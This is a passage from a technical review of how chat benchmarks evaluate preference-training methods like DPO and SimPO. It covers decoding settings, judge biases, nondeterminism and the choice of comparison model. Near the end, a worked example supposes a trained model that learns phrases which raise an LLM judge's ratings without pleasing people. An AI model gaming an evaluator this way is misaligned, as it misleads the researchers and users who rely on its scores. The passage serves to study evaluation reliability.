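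AlpacaEval 2 mostly showed the opposite pattern, with six of the seven models scoring higher when sampled. Song and colleagues suggest that this is because half of its prompts seek information and many are fairly easy, whereas more than half of Arena-Hard's involve coding and debugging. An unlikely token can ruin a program but may just make an explanation more varied. A temperature chosen on one benchmark may therefore work poorly on another. Song and colleagues also tested the SimPO team's released checkpoints and found that preference training reduced the spread between sampled runs on several benchmarks.

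### Three temperatures, two judges

In *Before and After Temperature*, Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 500 creative prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. Two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked the three answers to each prompt by creativity, with instructions to penalize incoherence. The first-place counts include ties.

| Judge | 0.3 ranked first | 0.8 ranked first | 1.5 ranked last |
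|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 217 | 293 | 499 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 248 | 321 | 500 |

Three co-authors ranked the answers to 150 of the prompts without knowing which temperature had produced each answer. They also ranked the answers from 1.5 last almost every time, and their average ranks for 0.3 and 0.8 were nearly equal. So for this model, a moderate change in temperature made only a modest difference to the answers, and a large one made them much worse. By the researchers' count, 88% of the tokens sampled at 1.5 were outside the model's 200 most likely.

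The study covers one model, so it does not show at what temperature this collapse would begin for a DPO or SimPO model. A model with a sharper token distribution should stay coherent at higher temperatures, because its likely tokens start out much more probable than the rest. If an evaluator picked a temperature close to where collapse begins, the method that produced the sharper model could win just because its answers were still readable.

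The temperature used to generate answers can also change how well a judge's scores track human ratings. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the correlation between human ratings and a Qwen2.5-7B judge's scores was 0.31 for answers generated at low temperature, 0.44 at medium and 0.18 at high. These figures are only suggestive, because the answers came from GPT-2, a very old model, and each temperature group was small.

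### Different decoding under one benchmark name

For AlpacaEval 2, Meng and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7 for Mistral-Base, 0.5 for Mistral-Instruct and 0.9 for both Llama 3 models. All three values came from DPO models. They took 0.7 from the settings for Zephyr, an earlier DPO model, and 0.5 from a DPO model released by the company Snorkel. They had found 0.9 by tuning DPO on Llama-3-Base.

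The team used greedy decoding for Arena-Hard and the official temperatures for MT-Bench, which differ by question category. When SimPO's gain differs between AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, the prompts are only one possible reason, because the decoding rule also differs.

Later studies sampled answers differently. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, tested whether DPO learns more from prompts on which a model's possible answers differ widely in quality. They used a temperature of 0.7 on both benchmarks.

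| Study | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the starting model | Greedy |
| Guo and colleagues | 0.7, at most 2,048 tokens | 0.7, at most 4,096 tokens |
| Mahadik and colleagues | Greedy | Greedy |

Scores from different rows are not comparable, even when the judge is the same. Comparisons within a row are fairer but may hold only for that row's setting. On UltraFeedback, Guo and colleagues found that a Llama model trained on their selected half of the prompts beat one trained on a random half by 1.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 with length control and 1.2 on Arena-Hard. They reported standard errors of one to two points for their scores. A modest difference in how the two models respond to temperature could erase or double gains of this size.

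Mahadik and colleagues computed their Elo ratings from answers sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, and these ratings span 295 points between DPO settings. They used greedy decoding for their AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores.

### The case for greedy decoding and its limits

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) uses greedy decoding for every model on AlpacaEval 2, with at most 1,024 new tokens. The stated reason is that this "eliminates sampling variance", so any difference can be attributed to the trained model. Greedy decoding does remove that variance, but it tests each model on only one answer per prompt, which may not be typical of the answers the model gives when sampled.

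In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026), greedy and sampled averages on mathematical reasoning were within 1.7 points of each other for Qwen2.5-Math checkpoints. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill they differed by 12 to 18 points, because greedy decoding sent the model into endless repetition. Greedy decoding, which is meant to remove noise, also increased the spread between training seeds, from at most 1.0 point under sampling to between 2.7 and 9.6.

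Greedy decoding can also create a gain. *The Latent Bridge* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, compares plain text with a newer way of passing information from a slow model to a fast one. On one game, the newer method's lead was an artifact of greedy decoding. On Space Invaders, both methods scored about 15 to 18 with greedy decoding, against 107 for the fast model alone, but with sampling all three scored between 107 and 117. These agents choose among only a few actions, so the effect may be weaker in chat.

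### Temperature 0 is not deterministic

Greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same prompt, even though it involves no random draw. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, $(256+1)+1$ gives 256 because each added 1 is lost to rounding, while $256+(1+1)$ gives 258.

Rounding would not matter if the sums were always done in the same order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) relays an argument from the company Thinking Machines Lab that the order usually changes because of batching. A server processes several requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different probabilities depending on what else the server is handling. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this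 can change which token ranks first when the top two are almost tied. The model then generates every later token from a different beginning.

The initial differences are tiny. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the top token's probability varied across batch sizes with a standard deviation of about 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points in BF16, and below 0.1 in FP16, a more precise 16-bit format. Most of these differences do not change which token is chosen, and many token changes do not affect the score.

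The effect on a whole benchmark can still be large. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy moved by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature 0. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites shifts of up to 16.6 points from changing only the software that runs the model. These are extremes, and an average over hundreds of chat prompts will usually move much less.

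Meng and colleagues and Song and colleagues both ran the unmodified Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard with greedy decoding, but the first team reported a score of 22.3 and the second 23.5. The judge, the template, the software or rounding could explain the difference equally well. The 1.2-point difference equals SimPO's Arena-Hard gain over DPO for that starting model.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that numerical variation is negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A sharper model has fewer near-ties between candidate tokens, so its greedy answers should be easier to reproduce.

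Software that keeps the order of additions fixed can remove the problem, but it is slower. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), the server's throughput fell by 56% when one request needed a deterministic answer and forced the whole batch onto the slower software. That slowdown is serious for a commercial service but probably bearable for 805 prompts. Fixing the evaluation seed does not solve the problem, because the seed controls the random draws and not the arithmetic. Score variation across evaluation seeds is a separate issue that belongs with error bars.

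### Prompts and providers on GPQA-Diamond

The research organization Epoch AI compared how four popular evaluation libraries run GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The libraries used different combinations of prompt wording, system message and temperature, with a default temperature of 0 in one library, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the fourth. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant on so few questions, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much.

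The company hosting the model mattered more. Epoch AI ran the same open models through different providers and found score differences for every model, with larger effects for newer models than for established ones. Some providers returned empty or truncated answers, and some enforced a lower length limit than they advertised. One ignored the setting for how long the model should reason. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers after three retries, which it does not normally do, so its results somewhat overstate the effect on a careful evaluation. A team that runs its own model locally and an older one through a provider could therefore report an improvement that is several points too large because of the older model's technical failures.

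### Three policies for choosing the settings

An evaluator can use one decoding setting for all methods, each model's recommended setting, or a setting tuned separately for each method, and this choice can change the measured gap between models. In AlpacaEval 2 results from Song and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 26.8 with greedy decoding and 29.2 with sampling, while Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 15.4 and 13.0. Llama leads by 11.4 points if both models use greedy decoding, 16.2 if both use sampling, and 13.8 if each uses the setting that gives it the higher score.

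Generating every model's answers with the same setting shows which model to choose for a system whose settings can't be changed. Readers can easily check that the setting was the same, and researchers can't favour a method by giving it special treatment. The shared value can still favour one method, especially if it came from tuning that method alone.

Testing a model at its recommended settings shows what users get if they follow the developer's instructions. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) uses each model's defaults for this reason, and *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) runs Qwen3 at the recommended temperature of 0.6 with top-p 0.95. This policy works well for finished products but badly for a new training method, because only the people proposing the method could recommend its settings.

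Tuning decoding settings separately for each method shows how well each one can perform. This is the most relevant comparison for a claim that SimPO beats DPO as a training method. As with tuning $\beta$ or the learning rate, each method needs the same number of trials, on prompts that do not appear in the reported benchmark.

Trying another temperature takes less compute than trying another learning rate, because it requires no training. Researchers could tune decoding on held-out prompts for the headline result and also publish both methods' scores at several settings, such as greedy decoding and temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. If the new method scores higher at every setting, its advantage doesn't depend on which of them the researchers preferred. Otherwise, the researchers should state the temperature at which the gain holds.

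## Choosing the judge

After both models have answered the prompts, a judge decides which answers are better. Chat benchmarks use a language model as the judge because people are slow. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its graduate annotators needed 7.3 minutes on average for an easy comparison of two answers. At that speed, one person would need about 98 hours to judge the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) puts the cost of judging one model with a language model at about 10 US dollars on AlpacaEval and 20 on Arena-Hard.

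The saving is large, but changing the judge can change which method wins. As with decoding settings, the choice of judge distorts a comparison when it shifts the two methods' scores by different amounts.

### How a model judge works

The evaluator fills a template with the benchmark prompt and one or two answers, then sends it to the judge. The template also contains instructions on what to value and how to reply. In pairwise judging, the judge receives two answers and picks the better one. In single-answer scoring, it receives one answer and returns a number, often from 1 to 10.

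Templates differ in what they reward. In the one that Liu and colleagues used, precise execution of the instruction comes first, an answer should contain no more than the user asked for, and the judge may not give ties or explanations. RewardBench 2 tests how well judges pick the best of four answers. Under its official template, the judge gives a short explanation before the score and considers qualities that include creativity, depth and level of detail. An answer with useful extra material could do well under this template and badly under the one that Liu and colleagues used.

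A full description of the judge includes the exact model version, the template, the order of the answers, the judge's temperature and the number of judgements per answer.

### The order of the two answers

Many judges change their verdict when the same two answers swap places. Feng and colleagues measured this with 13 judges and 650 questions, each with six answers. Every judge compared every pair of answers in both orders. In the easy set, the six answers came from models of very different ability. In the hard set, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often swapping the order produced a contradictory verdict, and how often a judge's separate scores for two answers agreed with its pairwise verdict.

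| Judge | Contradiction after swap, easy | Contradiction after swap, hard | Scores match verdict, easy | Scores match verdict, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 68.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 77.7% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% | 70.2% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.1% | 57.3% | 61.5% | 40.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% | – | – |

Some of these contradictions are random, because a judge can change its verdict even when the order stays the same. The human figures also include disagreement between people, since a different annotator saw each order.

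Liu and colleagues found even more contradictions when GPT-4o compared the answers of 15 models with the benchmarks' stored comparison answers. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed its choice on 58.3% of AlpacaEval pairs and 50.7% of Arena-Hard pairs. A judge that guessed at random would contradict itself on 50% of pairs, so the AlpacaEval figure is too high for guessing alone to explain, and position must have decided some of the verdicts.

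Order bias usually affects training methods equally. If the tested model's answer always comes first, every method gets the same advantage. The bias can still affect the gain when one method has more close comparisons than the other, because position matters most in those. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes most of the problem but requires twice as many judgments. If the two verdicts contradict each other, the pair counts as half a win.

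### Related models and preference leakage

Judges also tend to favour answers from their own model family. Part of the evidence is that models from the same family appear to judge answers similarly. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark that ranks models by how well their judgements match a stronger model's. When GPT-4o supplied the reference verdicts, an earlier GPT-4o version ranked second of 23 models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked tenth. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and the earlier GPT-4o version tied for seventh.

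The leading models on Arena-Hard changed order when one OpenAI judge replaced another. The template also changed, so the judge model may not account for the whole difference.

| Tested model | Score with default GPT-4 Turbo judge | Score with GPT-4o judge | Chatbot Arena rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.0 | 66.7 | 10 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 76.0 | 68.7 | 17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.5 | 67.0 | 18 |
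| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80.2 | 59.6 | 41 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash led GPT-4o by 7.0 points under the first judge and trailed it by 2.0 points under the second. Human voters on Chatbot Arena agreed with the first judge that Gemini 2.0 Flash is better than GPT-4o, but they agreed with the second judge that GPT-4o is better than Gemini 1.5 Flash.

A comparison of DPO with SimPO is less exposed to this bias, because both models were trained from the same starting model. But training can also make a model's answers closer to what a particular judge prefers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the judge is the same model that wrote the training data, or a close relative of it. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a base model on each set of answers. Each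 of the three models that wrote the answers then judged the fine-tuned models against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student trained on model $i$'s answers, and let $\bar W_i$ be that student's average win rate under judges $i$ and $j$. The leakage score is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i} + \frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right]$$

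The score is positive when each judge gives its own student a higher win rate than the other judge does. For Qwen-2.5-14B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 37.1% on Arena-Hard and 18.6% on AlpacaEval 2. If the two students were evenly matched on average, a score of 37.1% would mean that each wins about 69% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 31% when the other teacher is, so the choice of judge would decide the winner.

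Every large score involved Gemini. For students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, scores ranged only from −1.5% to 2.3%, but this may simply be because those two judges rate answers similarly. The score compares the judges only with each other, so it can't show which one is wrong.

GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback. Meng and colleagues trained models on those ratings with both DPO and SimPO, then used GPT-4 Turbo to judge them. Any leakage should therefore raise both methods' scores, but it would raise one more if that method fitted GPT-4's preferences more closely. Li and colleagues measured leakage through generated answers in their main experiment, so we cannot use their numbers to estimate the effect of shared ratings.

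### Scores and pairwise verdicts

A judge can give answer A a higher score than answer B and still choose B in a direct comparison. On Feng and colleagues' hard set, each of the four judges in the table above reached the same verdict in both formats on fewer than half of the pairs. Choosing at random among win, loss and tie would produce the same verdict on about a third.

Coarse scales are one reason a judge's scores can conflict with its pairwise verdicts. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-70B's scores on a five-point scale conflicted with its pairwise verdicts on 23.3% of pairs, including pairs with equal scores but a clear pairwise winner. Keeping only the most likely score also hides how sure the judge was. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 4 with probability 0.9 and a 5 with probability 0.1, and another answer a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with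 probability 0.4. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the expected scores are 4.1 and 4.4.

Wang and colleagues therefore asked for scores on a finer scale and used the expected value,

$$S = \sum_s s\,P(s \mid \text{answer})$$

rescaled to the original range. Conflicts fell to 14.9%. The method needs the judge's token probabilities, which not every provider exposes.

Pairwise judging can detect differences too small to change a rounded score. It can also turn a negligible difference into a win, especially when the judge's prompt doesn't allow ties. This helps to explain how SimPO could lead DPO on AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers in pairs, and tie with it on MT-Bench, which scores each answer separately.

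### Repeating the same judgement

Even with the answers, order and template fixed, a second call to the judge may return a different verdict. Yagubyan (June 2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how often this happens. The study used 29 questions, each with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, chosen to be close in quality. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1 and also scored each answer 50 times. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one:

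$$\text{FR} = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

The average flip rate was 13.6%, but the instability was concentrated in a minority of questions. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while 28% of questions had flip rates above 20%. One question reached 56%, and a rate above 50% is possible because a tie is a third outcome. The judges' average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, so they were often picking a winner between answers they rated nearly equal.

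A single verdict had an 86.6% chance of matching the majority of all 50. Reaching a 95% chance took 11 verdicts on average, and more than 50 on the less stable half of the questions. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of the 29 questions. However, Yagubyan concedes that GPT-4o-mini had written the answers labelled A, so a preference for its own text could explain part of this result. The study is small and uses two judges from one company.

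Averaging helps with harder choices too. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested judges on 1,753 RewardBench 2 examples, each with four answers, one of which is known to be best. GPT-5.4 picked the best answer 71.7% of the time when it scored each answer once, and 81.5% of the time when eight scores per answer were averaged, at five times the cost. About 70% of the improvement came from the first three scores.

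At temperature 0, averaging eight scores still raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%. This is possible because rounding and batching can change a judge's output between calls, just as they change greedily decoded answers.

Some of this improvement comes from breaking ties. Lail and Markham counted a tie for first place as an error, and averaging at temperature 1 cut the tie rate from 20.4% to 4.5%. The benefit may therefore be smaller on a benchmark that gives half credit for ties. Averaging removes only random error, so a judge that consistently favors models related to it will still favor them when eight scores are averaged.

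### The wording of the instructions

Yagubyan rewrote the judging template without changing its meaning and tested both versions on ten questions, with 20 comparisons each. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The sample is small and the questions were close to begin with, but an evaluator who tried several templates could plausibly find one that favours their own method.

Changing the meaning of a judge's prompt can improve its accuracy. Lail and Markham added one sentence suited to each category of question, such as an instruction to check whether the mathematical reasoning is valid. GPT-5.4's accuracy with one score rose from 71.7% to 74.7% overall and by 12 points on mathematics. They committed the sentences to their code repository before collecting any data, so they could not choose the wording based on the results.

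Detailed rubrics have less predictable effects. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, August 2026) tested how well judges assess the tool calls that AI agents make. For one pair of judge and tested model, a structured rubric raised the judge's agreement with a rule-based reference by 4.8 to 6.5 points. For another pair, the benefit was smaller, and the rubric lowered agreement on hard tasks.

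Keeping the criteria constant across comparisons can also make a judge more consistent. Without a fixed rubric, a judge may reward brevity in one comparison and detail in the next. When Feng and colleagues had a judge write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair of answers, contradictions after swapping the answers fell by a relative 16.1%.

### Large differences and small ones

Judges often agree on which models are better. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (March 2026), Song, Zheng and Xu had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score 32 models' answers to 100 writing tasks. At temperature 0, the average rank correlation between the judges' model rankings was 0.99. The correlation between their scores for individual answers averaged 0.72 across all the temperatures tested.

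The two figures are compatible because averaging over 100 tasks cancels much of the disagreement on individual answers. The models also differed widely, with average scores from 1.22 to 7.77 out of 10. All three judges ranked reasoning models highest, then instruction-tuned models, then base models. This is good evidence that a model judge can detect a large improvement, so one may be enough for a team checking whether preference training helped at all.

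The evidence is weaker for comparing two good methods with similar scores. The second- to fifth-ranked models were within 0.21 points of each other. Judges also agreed less on individual answers from better models, with correlations of 0.81 for base models and 0.76 for reasoning models at temperature 0. Qu and colleagues found their reversal when they replaced the Arena-Hard judge with GPT-4.1, and the models involved were much closer together than most of these 32.

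Judges can agree and still be wrong. In one task, a model had to write a pitch for a Chinese tutoring company. Gemini and Claude scored the pitch 9.9 and 9.3, although the business model in it had been illegal in China since 2021. When Song, Zheng and Xu made the judges recall relevant facts before scoring, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and Gemini's stayed at 9.9. Averaging the original scores would have made the mistaken rating look more certain.

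The benchmarks' agreement with people has also declined since their release. Liu and colleagues compared benchmark rankings of 23 models with Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted rankings from April 2025. The rank correlation was 0.746 for length-controlled AlpacaEval, for which Dubois and colleagues had reported 0.98. For Arena-Hard it was 0.905, down from the 0.967 reported at release and repeated by Li and colleagues. The style adjustment accounts for part of the drop, since the correlations were 0.815 and 0.936 without it. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models are also harder to rank.

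IFEval, a benchmark that uses simple programs to check whether answers follow formatting instructions, reached a correlation of 0.919 without a judge. The difference from Arena-Hard's 0.905 is too small to matter with 23 models, but IFEval's result shows that a high correlation across many models does not require a judge that is good at assessing answer quality.

### Errors that cancel and errors that favour one method

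Suppose people would prefer method $m$'s answer to the comparison model's on a share $w_m$ of prompts. The judge correctly recognizes a share $s_m$ of these wins and wrongly awards a win on a share $e_m$ of the other prompts. The measured win rate is then

$$\hat w_m = s_m w_m + e_m (1-w_m)$$

If $s$ and $e$ are the same for methods A and B, subtracting one measured win rate from the other gives

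$$\hat w_A - \hat w_B = (s-e)(w_A - w_B)$$

The false wins cancel and the gain shrinks. With $s=0.9$ and $e=0.1$, a true gain of 5 points appears as 4. As long as $s$ is larger than $e$, the better method still scores higher on average.

This protection disappears when the error rates differ. In the next example, people like the two methods' answers equally often, but the model trained with method B has learned to use phrases that raise the judge's ratings.

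| Case | True win rate | True wins recognized | Losses counted as wins | Measured win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 30% | 90% | 10% | 34.0% |
| Method B, same errors as A | 30% | 90% | 10% | 34.0% |
| Method B, favoured by the judge | 30% | 90% | 16% | 38.2% |

The favoured version of B appears 4.2 points better than A, although people see no difference. If people preferred A's answers slightly more often, with a true win rate of 33%, A's measured win rate would be 36.4%, still below B's. In the equal case, this judge agrees with people about 88% of the time across both methods' answers, so its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. Adding prompts would make the estimate of the false gain more precise but would not remove it.

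### Retired judges and exact replication

OpenAI has retired both the GPT-4 Turbo version that judged AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v0.1 and its successor, gpt-4-0125-preview. A developer in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* reported that the first model was unavailable before the second of its two announced shutdown dates. OpenAI says customers can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, but most researchers cannot count on that.

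Almost no one can therefore run an exact replication with new answers. Researchers can still reanalyse saved verdicts or judge every method again with a new model. If the ranking then changes, they may not be able to tell whether the new judge or different answers caused it. If the original answers and verdicts were saved, researchers could run the new judge on the same text and see where the verdicts differ.

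Some services replace a judge without changing its name. Microsoft's *model retirements* page scheduled Azure deployments of the same GPT-4 Turbo version to be upgraded to GPT-4o from March 2025. Make's *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* says old workflows on its automation platform will keep running, but on GPT-4.1, although the menu may still show the retired model's name. An evaluator who relied on either service could unknowingly report the wrong judge.

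OpenAI will also shut down other newer judges besides GPT-4.1. GPT-5 and o3 will shut down on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o in January 2027, on the same day as GPT-4.1. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but the notice date it lists for GPT-4.1 is only three months before shutdown.

### Choosing and validating a judge

At least one judge should have weights that anyone can download and keep. The evaluator should save the template, the software version and every verdict. Adding a second judge from another company makes it easier to detect a judge's preference for models from its own family. Neither judge should be closely related to the model that wrote or labelled the training data, especially if only one of the methods used that data.

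Combining judges does little to make their verdicts more consistent. Feng and colleagues found that a panel of three strong models gave inconsistent verdicts on 24.5% of hard pairs when the order of the responses was swapped, against 25.0% for its best member. Using a panel of weaker models lowered the rate from 41.5% to 40.0%. Having copies of a model debate each other usually made the verdicts less consistent. Reporting the gain under each judge separately is more useful, because an average can hide that two judges prefer different methods.

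Researchers should validate a judge against people's verdicts on answers like those in the actual comparison. Verma and colleagues found that QwQ-32B was the judge closest to their rule-based reference when it could see the correct tool calls, while GPT-OSS-120B was closest to human annotators on a subset of 120 difficult records. A team would therefore have chosen a different judge depending on whether it validated only against the rules or against people.

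When comparing two training methods, the evaluator can measure the judge's average error for each method by collecting human judgments on a random subset of the benchmark prompts. Annotators should see each method's answer beside the comparison model's without knowing which model wrote which. More than one person should judge each pair, because people also disagree on close cases. The judge's error for a method is the win rate the judge gives it minus the win rate people give it on the same prompts. If the two methods' errors differ, the evaluator can correct the measured gain by subtracting the difference.

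This check needs more labels than most teams collect. In the example above, the judge's bias was 4.2 points. If its errors on the two methods' answers are independent, a subset of 120 prompts would estimate that bias with a standard error of 4.4 points. Reducing the standard error to half the bias would take about 530 prompts. A small human-labelled subset can rule out a judge with a large bias, but it can't confirm a gain of two or three points.

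## Choosing the comparison model and correcting for length

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard compare every method with the same comparison model instead of with the other methods, mainly to keep costs down. For each starting model, Meng and colleagues tested ten models (the SFT model and nine preference-trained versions). Judging each of the ten against the comparison model on AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts takes 8,050 verdicts, while judging all 45 pairs of the ten would take 36,225.

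The drawback is that one method's gain over another then depends on a third model, the comparison model. Changing it can change the size of the gain and sometimes its sign.

### The strength of the comparison model

Suppose the judge's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If $p_{AB}$ is the probability that the judge prefers A's answer to B's, the results of A and B against a comparison model C determine how they would do against each other:

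$$\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}} = \frac{p_{AC}}{1-p_{AC}} \bigg/ \frac{p_{BC}}{1-p_{BC}}$$

Take a method A that would beat method B on 60% of prompts. The same advantage produces very different gains against different comparison models.

| Comparison model | B's win rate | A's win rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much stronger than both | 5.0% | 7.3% | 2.3 |
| Equal to B | 50.0% | 60.0% | 10.0 |
| Much weaker than both | 95.0% | 96.6% | 1.6 |

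Gains from different parts of the scale are therefore hard to compare. SimPO's length-controlled gain over DPO was larger for Llama-3-Instruct (4.4 points) than for Llama-3-Base (3.8 points). By the formula, however, SimPO would beat DPO directly on more prompts with Llama-3-Base (about 55.9%) than with Llama-3-Instruct (about 54.5%). The 6.4-point gain for Mistral-Base corresponds to about 60.6%. These conversions are rough because the published win rates are averages over prompts of varying difficulty.

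### Circular preferences

The formula fails when preferences are circular, meaning that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Win rates can be circular even if the judge ranks the answers to each prompt consistently. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of three kinds of prompts, and the judge ranks the models' answers as follows.

| Kind of prompt | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A | B | C |
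| Advice | B | C | A |
| Fiction | C | A | B |

With C as the comparison model, A wins only on coding and scores 33.3%, while B wins on coding and advice and scores 66.7%, so B leads by 33.3 points. With B as the comparison model, A wins on coding and fiction and scores 66.7%. B scores 50% against itself by definition, so A now leads by 16.7 points, although the answers and the judge are the same.

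Two models can switch rank when scored against a third, even if there is no cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Suppose A beats B on 55% of prompts, A beats C on 60%, and B beats C on 62%. A beats both other models directly, but B scores higher than A when C is the comparison model.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for circular verdicts on single AlpacaEval prompts, where the judge prefers model A to B, B to C, and C to A. They had the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 4.0% to 8.5% of prompts had circular verdicts, depending on which three models they tested, and the rate was highest when all three were similar in quality. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% for every group of models, close to the 25% expected from a judge that picked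 each winner at random.

Order bias explains part of this circularity. On more than 96% of prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo's preference in at least one of the three comparisons depended on the order of the answers. But GPT-4 Turbo produced some circular verdicts even on prompts where order made no difference. Judging in both orders reduced GPT-4 Turbo's circular verdicts by 17% to 44% compared with picking one order at random. Allowing ties and having the judge reason step by step each made circular verdicts more common.

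Averaging the judge's preferences over the whole benchmark removes most circles. Xu and colleagues found no full circle in the average win rates of 20 models when GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair of answers in both orders, but smaller inconsistencies remained. For example, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o tied at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo should therefore also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72% of the time.

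Inconsistencies of this size can still change a leaderboard. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the comparison model, which gave 20 rankings. On average, only 61% of models had the same position in any two rankings, and only 20% had the same position in all 20. Many of these moves were probably swaps between nearly equal models, but papers on alignment methods usually compare such models.

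### Prompts that reveal nothing

A very strong or very weak comparison model also wastes prompts. If it beats both methods on a prompt, or loses to both, plain win-or-loss verdicts don't show which method is better.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measured this on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0. The "anchor" is the comparison model. Five open-weight judges compared every pair among 22 models, giving 866,250 verdicts. For each judge, the researchers ranked the models using all pairs, then ranked them again using only the comparisons with a single anchor, repeating the second ranking with each of the 22 models as the anchor.

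They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best comparison model was the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B, with a tau of 0.957. The worst was o3, the strongest model in the set, with 0.818. Gemma put about 5 of the 231 model pairs in the wrong order, and o3 about 21. The low-ranked Llama 4 Maverick was almost as poor as o3, at 0.827.

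OpenAI's o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. When o3 was the comparison model, only 45% of prompts on average were informative about a pair of models. Even with o3 Mini, the best choice of comparison model, the average was only 61%.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then calculated how many prompts a benchmark needs to detect a difference between two models 80% of the time, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The first column is the better model's share of the informative prompts.

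| Better model's share | Informative prompts needed | Total prompts if 61% are informative | Total prompts if 45% are informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |

Arena-Hard 2.0, with 750 prompts, and AlpacaEval, with 805, are both too small for the 55% case. A test that also used the size of each win needed fewer prompts, but still about 930 at an average level of informativeness.

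The original SimPO comparison was probably worse in this respect. Against GPT-4 Turbo, DPO's raw win rate was 12.5% and SimPO's was 20.8%. If each verdict had been a plain win or loss, the two methods' results could have differed on at most 33.3% of prompts, and only if they never won on the same prompt. AlpacaEval records a probability for each verdict, so the remaining prompts still provide some information.

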